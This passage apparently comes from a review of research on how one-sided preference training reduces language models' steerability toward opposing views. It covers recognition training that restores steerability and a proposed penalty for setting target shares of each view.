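| Recognizes which answer fits which view | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default figure before training is 50% because the average covers models trained in both directions. Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. It fell just as far on work and family, which the models never saw in training, so they had learned a general preference rather than a list of answers.

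The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully expresses the requested view. When told to take the view opposed to their training, the models scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after. Even models that almost always picked the trained option in multiple choice could usually argue for the other side in prose.

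Dierking and colleagues also used reward training with a KL penalty. They report the reciprocal of β, which is converted here to match the convention above. The trained side was the default on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free text, however, the loss depended on the length of training, and the models with the weakest penalty kept more steerability than those with a strong one. Training pressure therefore isn't a single quantity with a consistent effect.

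Some disagreement in the preference labels did little to preserve variety. At the weakest penalty, the model defaulted to the trained side on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them favoured the other side, and 70% when 45% did. Except when the split was close to even, the reward model had learned which view was in the majority and applied it to nearly every question.

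### Restoring the lost side

A model may ignore an instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may be able to identify that answer and still give a different one. To tell these cases apart, Dierking and colleagues described a view and asked the model which of two answers expressed it. The model also failed this test on most of the questions where steering failed.

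Further training the one-sided models only on recognition questions, covering both views, restored steerability to 95% on average and to at least 77% in every run. The models mostly kept their trained default, but in one of the twelve runs the trained side remained the default on only 35% of questions. In free text, steerability rose to 6.63, above its original level, but only about 87% of the answers were usable.

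The quick recovery suggests that the one-sided training had made the other view hard to reach but had not erased it. It is weaker evidence that models become less steerable because they lose recognition, since the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording and practice on one may help with the other. A second experiment with American survey questions casts more doubt on that explanation. When the researchers trained models towards one side of political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

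### What this means for deployed models

Dierking and colleagues say that their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many goals and values. Their models were trained repeatedly to take the same side of one narrow question and saw no examples of following the opposite view. A commercial assistant is usually trained extensively to follow instructions, which may help it stay steerable. Dierking and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

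The multiple-choice result probably also overstates the practical loss. People mostly ask chatbots for text, and the one-sided models could still take the other side in text, though less fully. Multiple choice matters more when another program uses a model's answers, such as to simulate a survey.

Sorensen and colleagues provide independent evidence that released models have lost some steerability. They found that instruction-tuned models predicted individual people's answers worse than their base models did (see the section on prompts). Their comparisons can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Dierking and colleagues isolated a cause, though in artificial conditions. Together, these results make it likely that one-sided training signals contribute to the loss in deployed models, but they don't show how much.

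### Setting how often each view appears

Recognition training restores access to the other view but leaves the default one-sided. To control the default, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers state how often each view should appear and add a second penalty to the training objective:

(average reward) − β D(q‖p) − γ D(views in q‖target shares).

The last divergence compares only the shares of the views, and γ is its weight. The best solution changes how often each view appears and leaves the relative probabilities within each view as ordinary reward training would set them. The new share of a view is proportional to

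(its share under ordinary reward training)^(1−a) × (its target share)^a, where a = γ/(β + γ).

Suppose ordinary training gives one view 99% of the answers and the developers want an even split. If the penalty weights β and γ are equal, the split is 91 to 9. If γ is a hundred times β, the split is 51 to 49.

The second penalty still preserves variety between views as β shrinks. If the best answers for two views differ in reward by 0.1, ordinary training eliminates the lower-scoring view as β approaches zero. With an even target and γ = 1, that view keeps 47.5% of the answers. But the penalty doesn't preserve variety within a view, where training still concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. A model could split its answers evenly between individualism and collectivism and still have only one stock answer for each.

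The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses another language model as a judge. At each update, the model in training answers eight questions eight times each, and the judge places the relevant answers on a seven-point scale between the two views. The program tracks the positions of roughly the last 256 answers and gives extra credit to positions that are rarer than they should be.

The tally combines many questions, so the model can also meet an even target by always taking one side on half of them and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked the same question ten times might hear the same view ten times. Dierking and colleagues consider the combined target more natural because the mix of views across everything the model is asked matters most in use. A user who wants several perspectives on one question would need a separate target for each question, which takes many more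 samples.

The researchers have so far tried the method in two settings with one small model. In each, they rewarded one side of one value and set target shares for another value. The rewarded side became the default, and the shares for the other value moved closer to their targets. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability, and they suggest combining it with recognition training.
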